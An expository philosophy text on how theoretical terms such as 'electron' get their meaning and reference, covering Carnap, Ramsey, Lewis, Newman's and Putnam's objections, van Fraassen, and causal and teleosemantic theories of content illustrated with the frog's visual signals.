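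Critics reply that Mary can have the knowledge without the abilities. People can tell apart far more shades than they can remember. While Mary looks at one exact shade of red, she knows what it is like to see it, but a minute later she might be unable to pick it out from similar shades or imagine it precisely. Some philosophers conclude that she gains acquaintance with the colour, rather than a fact or an ability, much as someone who has read everything about a city becomes acquainted with it by going there. Jackson later gave up his conclusion that the physical facts leave something out. The ability reply seems to work better as an objection to that conclusion than as a full account of what happens to Mary.

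A blind person who has learned the whole colour circle from words cannot look at a tomato and recognise that it is red, and neither can a model that receives only text. Engineers could connect the model to a camera, and if Patel and Pavlick's results are a guide, it might learn to name colours from a small number of labelled examples. Comparing similarities could not show whether the model then knew what red is like or could only sort things by colour, because the pattern would be the same in both cases.

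## How the word "electron" reaches something nobody has seen

A blind person can learn about red from people who see it. Nobody has ever seen an electron, so what physicists know about electrons cannot come from anyone's experience of one. Philosophers call "electron" a theoretical term, a word that a theory introduces for something we do not observe directly.

Words like "electron" were a problem for the logical empiricists, a movement centred on Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s and 1930s. They held that a claim about the world has meaning only if experience could count for or against it, and many of them hoped to translate every such claim into words for things we observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013, revised 2026), Rudolf Carnap counted a property as observable if people can perceive it without instruments or inference. By this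 test, "blue" and "colder than" name observable properties, but "temperature" does not, because we see only the height of the liquid in a thermometer. Carnap admitted that observability is a matter of degree and that he was choosing where to draw the line.

### Definition by tests

The most direct way to give a theoretical term a meaning is to define it by what we would observe. This runs into trouble well before it gets to electrons, with dispositions, which are properties such as being soluble or fragile that concern what a thing does in certain conditions. Suppose we define "soluble" like this:

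*x* is soluble if and only if, whenever someone puts *x* in water, *x* dissolves.

In standard logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Carnap pointed out in "Testability and Meaning" (1936–37) that if we define "soluble" as "if it is put in water, it dissolves", then a wooden match that burned up yesterday without ever touching water counts as soluble. What we mean is that a soluble thing *would* dissolve if someone put it in water, but that concerns cases that never happen, which nobody observes.

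Carnap proposed a weaker kind of sentence, which applies only to things that someone tests:

If someone puts *x* in water, then *x* is soluble if and only if *x* dissolves.

The match no longer counts as soluble, but it doesn't count as insoluble either. Scientists can cover more cases by adding tests. For example, we might call a bar magnetic if it attracts iron filings, and also if it produces a current when it moves through a coil. But together the two tests imply that a bar that passes one will pass the other. An experiment could show this is false, so the sentences meant to explain the word "magnetic" also contain a claim about the world.

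Carnap came to accept this mixture. On his later view, a theory's axioms relate its theoretical terms to one another (electrons have negative charge), and further rules relate some of those terms to observations (a screen glows where electrons strike it). In 1939 he described the theory as "floating in the air" until such rules connect its lowest level to observations. The axioms and rules give "electron" only a partial interpretation, because they exclude some meanings but leave more than one possible. In a later logical treatment, a sentence is true if it holds on every interpretation that fits the axioms and the observations, false if it holds on none, and otherwise neither. Adding axioms narrows the range of interpretations that fit.

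### Hempel's dilemma

If observations test a theory, it is reasonable to ask why scientists need theoretical terms. Carl Hempel posed this as a dilemma in 1958. Suppose the purpose of the word "electron" is to connect one observation, a hot filament, with another, a glowing screen. If the theory connects them, we could write down the law that screens facing hot filaments glow, without mentioning electrons. If it doesn't, the word has no purpose, and we could drop it too.

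A theorem William Craig published in 1953 makes the dilemma more serious. If a mechanical procedure can list a theory's axioms, another can list axioms that contain no theoretical terms and have exactly the same observational consequences. The new list exists even though no scientist would want to work with it, since it is usually infinite and one needs the original theory to produce it.

Hempel escaped the dilemma by denying that theories connect observations only by deduction. He used the example of white phosphorus, treating its name as a theoretical term. White phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and catches fire at about 30 °C. It doesn't follow that whatever smells of garlic and dissolves in turpentine is white phosphorus, so nobody can deduce from the smell that a substance will catch fire. Craig's list for this theory would contain only truths of logic.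 Yet a chemist who found a substance with the first three properties would have good reason to expect it to catch fire at about 30 °C. The theoretical term supports this inference, which is probable but not certain, and Craig's method would lose it.

### Ramsey's sentence

Hempel's reply explains why the word is useful but not what it means. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had found a way in 1929 to state a theory without its theoretical terms while keeping its claims about unobserved things. Take a toy theory of a vacuum tube:

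1. Every hot filament sends electrons to any screen it faces.
2. Every screen to which a filament sends electrons glows.

Together these imply that every screen facing a hot filament glows. To form the Ramsey sentence, join the two claims, replace "electrons" with a variable, X, and add "there is a kind of thing X such that" at the front:

There is a kind of thing X such that every hot filament sends Xs to any screen it faces, and if a filament sends Xs to a screen, the screen glows.

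Write F*xy* for "*x* is a hot filament facing screen *y*", S*xzy* for "*x* sends *z* to *y*" and G*y* for "*y* glows". The Ramsey sentence is then

∃X [∀x∀y (Fxy → ∃z (Xz ∧ Sxzy)) ∧ ∀x∀y∀z ((Xz ∧ Sxzy) → Gy)].

The sentence no longer contains the word "electron", but it still implies that the screens glow, along with everything else the original theory implied in the vocabulary we had before. Ramsey compared a theory to a story that begins "Once upon a time". Later sentences about the hero make sense only as part of the story, and later claims about electrons likewise have to go inside the original "there is a kind of thing X".

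This also avoids a circle that Joseph Sneed described in 1971. Every way of measuring a force relies on some law of mechanics that itself involves force, so we seem to need the law to make the measurements that would check it. The Ramsey sentence requires only that some quantity fit both the laws and the observations.

Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (2)* (2022) describes the drawback that a theoretical concept becomes a "ghost" or "shadow" of a concept. Carnap accepted this. In the 1950s he took the Ramsey sentence as the factual part of a theory and added a conditional to explain the theory's terms: if anything plays the role the theory describes, then electrons do. This conditional, now called the Carnap sentence, has no observational consequences of its own.

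### Lewis's definition

David Lewis, who argued that Mary gains an ability when she sees red, turned Ramsey's method into a way of defining theoretical terms. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he gave up the search for a special vocabulary for observations and divided words into new ones that a theory introduces and old ones that people already understood. The old words can be of any kind, including "cause", "part" and "sends".

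Lewis's proposal is that electrons are the things that do all this. If T(X) stands for everything after "there is a kind of thing X such that" in the Ramsey sentence, then

electrons = the kind Y such that, for every kind X, T(X) is true if and only if X = Y.

A theory can define several terms at once without going in a circle. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, imagines a detective who suspects that a couple committed a series of murders. The detective calls them Jack the Ripper and Jill the Slasher, and describes what each did and how they are related. If one couple fits the description, both names get their referents at once. "Electron", "proton" and "charge" could get theirs in the same way.

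Lewis held that if nothing fits a theory, its new terms name nothing. For example, eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, which we now say does not exist. If several things fit a theory equally well, Carnap would let its terms refer to any of them. Lewis thought this conceded too much to the view that theories are only calculating devices. He preferred to say that the terms name nothing in this case too, and that scientists can reasonably hope for theories that only one thing fits.

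The toy theory could fail by this standard. A hot filament also sends light to the screen, and if the screen is a kind that glows when light hits it, both electrons and light fit the two sentences. We could add a third sentence, that a magnet beside the tube bends the path of these things, which is true of electrons but not of light. Lewis observed that a stronger theory is less likely to fit several things but more likely to fit none.

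That risk matters because most theories contain mistakes. In 1904 J. J. Thomson pictured electrons embedded in a ball of positive charge, and in 1913 Niels Bohr had them orbiting a nucleus like planets. Physicists have given up both pictures, yet it would be odd to say that Thomson and Bohr were talking about nothing. Lewis suggested that a term refers to whatever comes closest to fitting the theory, as long as it comes close enough, but he didn't specify how close. Papineau (1996) adds in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions belong to the definition. Stathis Psillos proposed that only a core description of what the thing causes should count. This would let Thomson and Bohr refer to the same particles, but we would have to identify the core.

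### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell proposed in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics gives us only structural knowledge of the external world. We are acquainted with our perceptions, and we infer that their causes stand in relations with a matching structure, but we know nothing else about those causes. The mathematician Max Newman argued in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would amount to almost no knowledge at all.

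Two relations have the same structure if we can pair the things they relate, one to one, so that the first relation holds between two things exactly when the second holds between their partners. For instance, "is taller than" among three people has the same structure as "is later than" among three dates. Now suppose a theory claims only that there are three unobserved things, and that some relation puts them in order from first to last. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 provide a model, in which the relation consists of the pairs

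(1, 2), (2, 3), (1, 3).

Take any three things, such as the Moon, a teaspoon and Napoleon. Pair the Moon with 1, the teaspoon with 2 and Napoleon with 3, and copy the pattern:

(Moon, teaspoon), (teaspoon, Napoleon), (Moon, Napoleon).

In logic, any set of ordered pairs is a relation, whether or not the pairs have anything interesting in common. So there is a relation that puts the Moon, the teaspoon and Napoleon in order, and the theory is true of them. Three things form nine ordered pairs, counting the pair of each thing with itself, and each pair can be in a relation or out of it. There are therefore 2⁹ = 512 relations, six of which put the three things in order from first to last. The same is true of any three things, so the theory could be false only if there were the wrong number of things.

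The same method works for a structure of any size or complexity. If the structure has *n* places and the world has *n* things, we can pair each thing with a place and define a relation that holds among the things exactly when the structure relates their places. So a claim that some relation with a given structure holds among unobserved things is true whenever there are enough of them, and we could learn from it only how many there are.

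Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman on 24 April 1928. He wrote that he had not really meant that we know only structure, since he had always assumed that perceived and unperceived things could be next to each other in space and time. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the text of the letter is missing a "not", which bears on how Russell understood the challenge.

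Newman's objection also limits what a pure thinker could think about the world. Chalmers suggested that a mind without senses could suppose that three quantities are related by a certain law. This supposition is nearly empty if it means only that some relation among them has a certain mathematical form. The mind would need a concept such as cause to suppose anything more.

### The objection applied to Ramsey sentences

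In 1985 William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman pointed out that Ramsey sentences face the same difficulty. Nobody has seen a filament send an electron anywhere, so a strict empiricist might treat "sends" as a theoretical term too. The toy theory then becomes:

There is a kind of thing, X, and a relation, R, such that (1) whenever a hot filament faces a screen, R holds among the filament, something of kind X, and the screen; and (2) whenever R holds among a filament, something of kind X, and a screen, the screen glows.

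Suppose that every screen facing a hot filament glows. Let the Moon be the only member of X, and let R hold between a filament, the Moon and a screen exactly when the filament is hot and faces the screen. Both conditions are then true. The theory's Ramsey sentence therefore requires only that the screens glow and that there is at least one thing to put in X, even though the theory seemed to describe invisible particles that cause the glow.

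Jeffrey Ketland proved a general version in 2004. A Ramsey sentence of this kind is true exactly when the theory has a model that matches the observable facts and contains the right number of unobserved things. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) points out that the sentence implies everything the theory predicts about observable things, so a dark screen facing a hot filament would refute it. A common misreading is that the sentence implies only how many unobserved things there are.

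### Putnam's permutation

Newman left the words for observable things alone. From the late 1970s, Hilary Putnam argued that their reference is no more secure than that of "electron". The simplest version of his point uses a permutation, which moves each thing in a domain to a new position so that every position is filled exactly once. Suppose the world contains one filament, one electron and one screen, and let the permutation π take the filament to the electron, the electron to the screen, and the screen to the filament. We can use it to give every word a new interpretation:

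| Word | Ordinary interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the filament" | the filament | the electron |
| "the electron" | the electron | the screen |
| "the screen" | the screen | the filament |
| "glows" | true of the screen | true of the filament |
| "hits" | holds from electron to screen | holds from screen to filament |

"The electron hits the screen" is true on the ordinary interpretation. On the new interpretation, "the electron" refers to the screen, "the screen" refers to the filament, and "hits" is true of the screen and the filament, in that order, so the sentence is still true. "The electron glows" is false on both interpretations.

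This works for every sentence. If a name refers to *a* and a predicate applies to the things in a set P, let the name now refer to π(a) and the predicate apply to the set π(P), which contains π(x) for each *x* in P. Then

a is in P if and only if π(a) is in π(P),

so no simple sentence changes its truth value. "Not", "and" and "every" build complex sentences from simple ones in the same way on both interpretations, so no complex sentence changes either. Even a complete list of which sentences are true would therefore not determine what a single word refers to.

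Putnam drew the stronger conclusion that it makes no sense to suppose that a theory that fits all possible evidence might still be false. Any consistent theory has a model, and if the world contains enough things, we can copy that model onto it as Newman did. The theory is then true on some interpretation, and Putnam's conclusion follows if nothing makes that interpretation wrong. Lewis, who wrote that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, acknowledged that Newman had anticipated the argument.

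Lewis thought the argument refutes one theory of reference, on which *all* our words get their reference together by making our total theory true. His detective gave reference only to "Jack" and "Jill", using words such as "murder" that already had it. This method can explain how "electron" gets its reference from older words, but not how the older words got theirs.

### Words for both seen and unseen things

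The Moon could stand in for electrons in the toy theory only because we treated "sends" as a new word with no fixed meaning. If we restore its ordinary meaning, the Moon no longer fits the theory, since no filament sends the Moon to a screen. Lewis had already made this reply in 1970 to John Winnie's proof that a theory always fits more than one set of things. Winnie allowed "is bigger than" to mean something different when applied to unobserved things. Lewis saw no reason to allow this, and thought science was full of words that apply to both observed and unobserved things.

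A strict empiricist can ask how we know what "bigger than" means when it is applied to things nobody can see. Putnam pointed out in the 1960s that "red" seems to apply equally to apples and to Newton's invisible particles of light. Carnap's approach would have been to use two words, "red₁" for what we see and "red₂" for what we don't. If we split every word this way, Newman's objection applies again in full.

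But splitting "bigger than" seems artificial. Someone can sort grains of sand by size with the naked eye, then sort finer grains with a magnifying glass and still finer ones with a microscope. The relation doesn't change when the grains become too small to see. A person with worse eyesight would need the magnifying glass sooner, and it would be strange if "bigger" changed its meaning at a larger grain size for them. "Sends" is less clear, because an electron travelling through a tube has no definite path, unlike a thrown ball.

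Zahar (2004), who uses Ramsey sentences to defend a structural view of science, argues in *Ramseyfication and structural realism* that the charge of triviality comes from ignoring how central observation is to science. This answers the objection that a Ramsey sentence implies only how many things there are, but not Ketland's result, which already takes the observations into account. *Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization* (2005) argues that neither structural realism nor belief in Ramsey sentences collapses into anti-realism, the view that we have no knowledge of unobservable things.

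Words that apply to both seen and unseen things are no help against Putnam, who reinterprets those words as well.

### Real causes

Another natural objection is that the Moon does not *cause* the screen to glow. If R has to be a causal relation, we can't choose it by listing whatever filaments and screens we like. On this reading, Russell's claim was about the particular relations that produce our perceptions, not about some relation or other. Votsis has defended Russell along these lines, and argues in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that the charge of triviality fails to show that structural knowledge is uninformative.

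This seems to be a good answer to Newman, but it gives up the claim that we know *only* structure, because causation is more than a pattern of pairs. An empiricist who accepts this answer must also explain how we know that unobserved things cause anything. Hume would point out that we see a filament grow hot and then a screen glow, but never see one cause the other.

Many philosophers would object to Putnam that "electron" refers to electrons because electrons are among the causes of our using the word. Putnam replied that this is just more theory. We can apply the permutation to "causes" too, and "electrons cause our use of the word 'electron'" will be true on the new interpretation along with everything else.

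Lewis answered that Putnam had misunderstood the constraint, which requires that the things a word refers to really do cause our use of it. It is not enough for the sentence "electrons cause our use of the word" to be true on some interpretation. Putnam can always ask what "really do cause" refers to, and any reply will contain more words for him to reinterpret. Lewis granted that nobody can win the argument under these rules, but noted that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another." A person may have correctly described how words get their reference, using words that get theirs in the same way.

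Lewis seems right that if the world fixes what "electron" refers to, it does so whether or not anyone can state how without using language. But his reply doesn't show that causes fix the reference, and he preferred another answer.

### Natural properties

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis used the word "property" so broadly that there is one for every collection of things, however miscellaneous. But he held that a few properties are natural, meaning that the things that have them are objectively alike. Electrons all have the same mass and charge, while the Moon, a teaspoon and Napoleon have no such similarity. Lewis suggested, crediting G. H. Merrill, that words refer to natural properties when they can. On this view, the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances making people's beliefs true against giving their words natural properties to refer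 to.

Suppose the three things are particles with different masses. Six relations put them in order, but only two, "heavier than" and "lighter than", order them by mass. The other four are mere lists of pairs. If the theory requires a natural relation, it is no longer true of every set of three things, since it would be false of three particles that did not differ by degrees in any natural respect.

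The restriction also helps with Lewis's demand that only one kind fit a theory. A filament sends out vast numbers of electrons, so the kind "electrons except this one" satisfies the toy theory as well as electrons do. Gerhard Schurz proposed in 2005 that the variables in a definition like Lewis's should stand only for natural kinds, which would exclude this made-up kind.

Naturalness is not enough by itself, because "heavier than" and "lighter than" are equally natural and both fit. To choose between them, we also have to link the theory to something else, either through words we already understand or through causes. For example, we can add that the heavier of two things makes its side of a balance go down.

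Putnam called Lewis's privileged classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists think they are discovering which properties are fundamental, and that anyone who takes physics at face value already believes in natural properties. It is harder to explain why our words should tend to refer to them. Most of our words, such as "cat" and "pencil", refer to things far removed from fundamental physics. Lewis allowed that naturalness comes in degrees, and that a property is less natural the longer its definition in fundamental terms. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, examines several ways to make this more credible, including a "parochial" standard for which things are fit to be referred to.

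Even if the restriction is legitimate, the view that a Ramsey sentence captures a theory's structure may still be wrong. On that view, two theories have the same structure exactly when their Ramsey sentences are logically equivalent. Dewar (2017), in *Ramsey equivalence*, argues that this gives implausible results about which theories are equivalent.

### Accepting a theory without believing it

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen set out constructive empiricism, a view of science that involves no claim to know about electrons. He held that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, which means that everything they imply about observable things is true, whether or not anyone observes those things. A scientist who accepts the theory of electrons uses it to design experiments and explain results, but need only believe that it is empirically adequate.

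According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theoretical Terms in Science*, van Fraassen accepted a realist account of what scientific statements mean, rather than returning to the logical empiricists' view. On this account, "There are electrons" is true if there are electrons, but he thought that science does not oblige anyone to believe it.

Newman's objection supports van Fraassen against people who claim to know only the structure of the unobserved world. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013) compares the two positions. Ketland's result shows that a structuralist who believes only the Ramsey sentence, and gives no word a fixed meaning for unobserved things, believes what van Fraassen does plus a claim about how many unobserved things there are. Anyone who wants to know more about electrons than this must claim knowledge beyond structure.

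Critics object to where van Fraassen draws the line between observable and unobservable. He counts the moons of Jupiter as observable, because an astronaut could go there and see them, but not the particles that leave tracks in a cloud chamber. A jet also leaves a trail, he noted, but we can look up and see the jet. It is hard to see why this difference should matter so much to what we have reason to believe. Empirical adequacy already covers dinosaurs no one saw and screens no one will ever look at, so van Fraassen accepts large inferences from what people have observed. He replied that accepting some risk of error is no reason to accept more, especially since believing that electrons exist doesn't subject a theory to any further tests.

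Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that using electrons gives a better reason to believe in them than theorising about them does. In the experiment he described, physicists changed the charge on a tiny ball of niobium by spraying it with electrons or with positrons, their positively charged counterparts. "If you can spray them, then they are real," he concluded. A constructive empiricist can redescribe the experiment as turning on one device and reading another. But the physicists chose the source based on their beliefs about electrons, and the charge changed in the direction they expected. The simplest explanation is that those beliefs were true. Van Fraassen would deny that being the best explanation makes a claim true, so his disagreement with his critics here is about inference in general.

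### Where the dispute stands

Philosophers still disagree about what Newman's objection establishes. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, separates two readings of it. On one, we know the structure of the relations between things but not which things they are. Lutz thinks such knowledge is far from trivial, and that on this reading the objection merely expresses structural realism. Philosophers also disagree about how to define theoretical terms. George Bealer argued in 1978 that Lewis had not produced proper definitions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Balcarras agreed in 2026 but defended Lewis's approach with some qualifications. According to the same article, which cites Panu Raatikainen, arguments like Putnam's remain a severe problem for Lewis's account unless something restricts what the variables can stand for.

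Newman's objection has a satisfactory answer for electrons. Physicists describe them with words such as "smaller than" and "causes", which people learn from things they can see and can use for things they cannot. Those who reject this answer must either give such words a separate meaning for unseen things or decline, like van Fraassen, to believe what physicists say about electrons. Putnam's argument cannot be answered on his terms, but nothing could meet those terms. Putnam exempted people who claim to grasp things by some supernatural power, and said only that their view was unscientific. Lewis asked why a mysterious grasp of a cat should fix what "cat" refers to any better than holding the cat does, since Putnam could reinterpret "grasps" as easily as "causes". If Lewis is right, a mind that could detect electrons without its senses would have the same difficulty saying what "electron"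 refers to.

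## What a frog's visual signal, or a brain in a vat, can refer to

Lewis's way of defining "electron" relies on older words that already refer to things. Many philosophers appeal to causes to explain how those words came to refer. They often begin with an animal that has no words, usually a frog catching flies.

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded the activity of single fibres in frogs' optic nerves. They placed a grey metal hemisphere in front of the frog's eye and used magnets to move small objects across its inner surface. They found four main kinds of fibre, which responded to different features of the scene. Fibres of one kind responded when a small, dark object moved into their part of the visual field, and kept responding if it stopped there. These fibres did not respond to a long, straight edge, to a change in the general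 lighting, or to a colour photograph of flowers and grass waved in front of the eye. They responded strongly when the researchers moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when the researchers fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", although a frog will leap at any small thing that moves like an insect or a worm, and will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. They also adapted a phrase from Kant, using "the physiological synthetic a priori" for the inherited way in which the frog's eye sorts what it receives. Kant was writing about judgements and what justifies them, and a nerve fibre makes no judgements, so the phrase fits the origin of the frog's categories better than their justification.

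### Two problems with "its cause"

A passing fly makes a small dark spot on the frog's retina, the spot changes the activity of several layers of cells, and the fibre fires. If the signal is about its cause, it could be about the fly, the spot or the activity of the cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of hearing a dog, where the candidates include the dog, its bark, the vibration of the eardrum and the movement of a tiny bone behind it. Philosophers call the object in the world the distal cause and the event at the sense organ the proximal cause. The distality problem is to explain how a signal can be about the distal cause.

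A separate problem arises when the frog seems to make a mistake. Suppose someone rolls a lead pellet past the frog and the fibre fires. If the signal is about whatever causes it, it must be about flies or pellets, so the frog was right, and by the same reasoning it can never be wrong. Jerry Fodor, who made this problem famous in 1984, called it the disjunction problem because the signal comes to mean "fly or pellet" instead of "fly".

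A theory could rule out the pellets and still leave open whether the signal is about flies or about the spots that flies make. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson separates this from the question of how the signal represents its object. Even if the signal is about the object in front of the frog, it may represent that object as a fly, as food, or only as something small, dark and moving.

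In 1977 Dennis Stampe proposed counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions. This excludes a drug or an electrode that makes the fibre fire, and perhaps pellets, if ponds normally have none. But in normal conditions the fly and the spot it makes on the retina both cause the firing, so the proposal doesn't help with the distality problem.

### What the signal indicates

Fred Dretske started from information. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a signal R indicates a condition C if and only if C obtains and, given certain background conditions,

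P(C | R) = 1.

Suppose the fibre fires 1,000 times, and there is a dark moving spot on the retina 990 of those times, a small object in front of the eye 970 times, and a fly 900 times. Strictly, the signal indicates none of these, but it comes closest to indicating the spot, because fewer things can go wrong between the retina and the fibre than between the fly and the fibre. If a signal referred to the cause it indicated best, it would tend to refer to something inside the frog.

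Indication also leaves no room for error, because by definition a signal cannot indicate a fly when there is no fly. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a signal represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as a diseased heart does. But he saw that the function may be unclear. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet can lead them up to water that kills them. Their own magnets have then failed if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the nearby magnetic field.

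Dretske's solution was to require that an animal have several ways of detecting the same thing and be able to learn new ones. Garson imagines a kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and by sound, and can learn to recognise them by smell. No fixed list of sights, sounds and smells includes everything that might come to trigger the rat's inner state for a snake, so the snake is the only constant thing that state could be about. Garson answers the objection that the list is finite at any given moment by saying that nothing in the rat has the function of responding to that particular list, only to whatever signals the rat learns to use.

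A frog hunts by sight alone, so on this account its visual signal is not about any definite thing beyond its eye. Dretske accepted this for simple detectors. But under his requirement, any perception an animal has without learning would also lack definite content, and by 1988 he seems to have dropped the requirement as a general rule.

Later theories based on information may not do better. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that even recent ones do not fully solve the problem of error and still pick out the wrong point in the causal chain.

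### Causes that depend on other causes

Fodor's own solution was to compare the different causes of the same thought. A fox in poor light can make someone think "dog". Fodor held that foxes cause this thought only because dogs do. If dogs didn't cause it, foxes wouldn't either, but dogs would still cause it even if foxes didn't. He called this asymmetric dependence and concluded that the thought is about dogs.

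Flies and pellets don't stand in this relation for the frog. Both set off its signal because they are small, dark and moving, and its eye cannot tell them apart. A change that stopped the eye responding to one would stop it responding to the other. Both responses depend on a more general link between the signal and small, dark, moving things. So on Fodor's theory the signal seems to be about such things, in which case a frog that snaps at a pellet is not mistaken.

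The theory does worse with the distality problem. Flies set off the signal only because spots on the retina do, while the spots would set it off even if no fly had made them. By the same reasoning as before, the signal is about the spots. Fodor replied that human thoughts of dogs don't depend on any particular retinal pattern, because dogs look different from different angles and people also recognise them by their barks or footprints. This is plausible for a person with the concept of a dog, but much less so for a fibre in a frog's optic nerve.

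### What the signal is for

Biological functions offer a different way to choose among the causes. On the most common account, a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to favour it. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is their function. Teleosemantic theories use such functions to explain what mental states are about.

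Ruth Millikan works out what the frog's signal is about from how the frog uses it. The signal guides a tongue-shooting mechanism whose function is to feed the frog. For that mechanism to have succeeded in the usual way in the past, there had to be food in front of the frog, so on Millikan's account the signal is about frog food. This solves the distality problem, which is to explain why the signal is about the food rather than the pattern on the retina, because the pattern doesn't feed the frog. It also means that a frog that snaps at an inedible pellet has misrepresented it as food.

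Critics think this gives animals thoughts too far from what they can detect. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them an inner state that occurs when they see red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state is about the absence of snorf. Yet if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would run towards it. Millikan accepts this implication of her theory, and replies that being nutritious is also invisible, so a tortoise could never represent anything as food if it could represent only what affects its senses.

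Karen Neander looks instead at what produces the signal. A frog's visual system cannot detect whether something is nutritious, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. Selection favoured a system that responds to small, dark, moving things, because enough of them were edible. Experiments with toads support this description of what the visual system responds to. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* explains that certain cells in a toad's brain respond to a small, elongated piece of cardboard moving lengthwise, but not to food that lacks those features.

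Neander rules out the spot on the retina as what the signal refers to, on the grounds that the visual system responds to the spot *as a means* of responding to the object, and not the other way round. The table gives her answer for the frog and three other answers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| What the frog's signal is about | Defender | Is snapping at a pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
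| Something small, dark and moving | Neander | No |
| Frog food | Millikan | Yes |
| Small, dark, moving frog food | Nicholas Agar | Yes |
| A fly, as a natural kind | Manolo Martínez | Yes |

Neander's theory still allows for error. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, which are not small, dark and moving in the right way.

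Neander's account suits vision scientists, who want to explain how the eye and brain pick out a moving speck. Millikan's suits someone who wants to explain why frogs have such a system. Daniel Dennett thinks that nothing further determines which account is right, and that this does no harm. That seems reasonable for a single nerve signal. It would be less acceptable for a person's belief that there is a fly in the soup, but people can also investigate flies, describe them and correct one another.

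Both accounts make content depend on history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the molecules form an exact copy of him. This "Swampman" would talk just as Davidson did, but he has no ancestors and has learned nothing. His parts therefore have no functions in Millikan's or Neander's sense, so he would have no beliefs. Some philosophers avoid this strange result by defining functions without history, for example by what *would* help an animal survive and reproduce. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that these theories have a problem whichever circumstances they use. If functions depend on what would help the animal in its actual circumstances, it may lose its visual representations whenever it is in total darkness. If they depend on what would help in standard circumstances, history is needed to determine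 which circumstances are standard.

### Keeping track of an object

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that Neander has not solved the distality problem. Garson describes one of Schulte's examples, in which an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads evolve to catch the red insects because they need potassium. The toad's visual system responds to the colour as a means of responding to the potassium, so Neander's rule implies that the signal is about potassium, even though she wanted perception to be about visible features.

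Schulte's alternative relies on perceptual constancy, the ability to keep track of a stable feature of an object while the signals from it change. Size is the easiest case. An object of height *h* at distance *d* takes up an angle

θ = 2 arctan(h / 2d)

in the visual field. An object 1 centimetre high takes up 2 degrees at a distance of 29 centimetres, and 32 degrees at 1.7 centimetres. Balthazar quotes Schulte's observation that the same cells in a toad's brain respond in both cases. No single retinal pattern accompanies their response, but a small object does. Schulte concludes that the response is about the object. Tyler Burge had already argued in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that constancies distinguish perception from mere sensitivity to a stimulus. He also objected that theories based on function count too many things as representations. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*,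 replies that a suitable function-based account of perception can meet this objection.

The frog's optic nerve passes only part of this test. Lettvin and colleagues got much the same response from the fibres when they made the light about 300 times dimmer. But they described the objects that triggered the fibres by visual angle, not real size. A 3-millimetre fly 18 centimetres away and a 3-centimetre beetle 1.8 metres away both take up about 1 degree, so the signal alone may not distinguish them. A tenth of a second of darkness also permanently ended a fibre's response to a motionless object, even though the object was still there when the light returned. Wood's chicks kept searching for an object after it disappeared behind a screen, which is better evidence of a state that is about the object.

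Constancy doesn't remove every rival, because the toad's cells might be about the presence of any one of a long list of retinal patterns. Schulte excludes the list by requiring that a perception be about its most natural, or least disjunctive, normal cause, a requirement that resembles Lewis's appeal to natural properties. Garson considers this *ad hoc* and prefers Dretske's answer, which excludes such lists by pointing to animals that can always add to them. Balthazar objects that if a species had always lived in such uniform conditions that its food produced only one retinal pattern, its capacity for constancy would never have made a difference, and the pattern would have been as regular a cause as the food. He also argues that Schulte's theory leaves a proximal candidate even in ordinary conditions, because of the way light and surfaces combine to produce colours.

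Few animals have lived in conditions that uniform. Constancy is therefore good evidence that a state is about something outside the animal, but a complete theory also seems to need functions or natural properties.

### Names and natural kinds

In lectures in 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that a name doesn't get its reference from the descriptions people associate with it. Suppose all someone believes about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but a man called Schmidt proved it and Gödel stole the manuscript. If "Gödel" meant "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", this person would be talking about Schmidt when they said that Gödel proved it. Kripke thought it obvious that they would be talking about Gödel and saying something false about him.

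On Kripke's alternative picture, someone gives a person or thing a name, and others pick up the name and pass it on. Each new speaker intends to use it for whatever the previous speaker did. This chain leads from the name "Gödel" back to Gödel even if everything people now believe about him is wrong.

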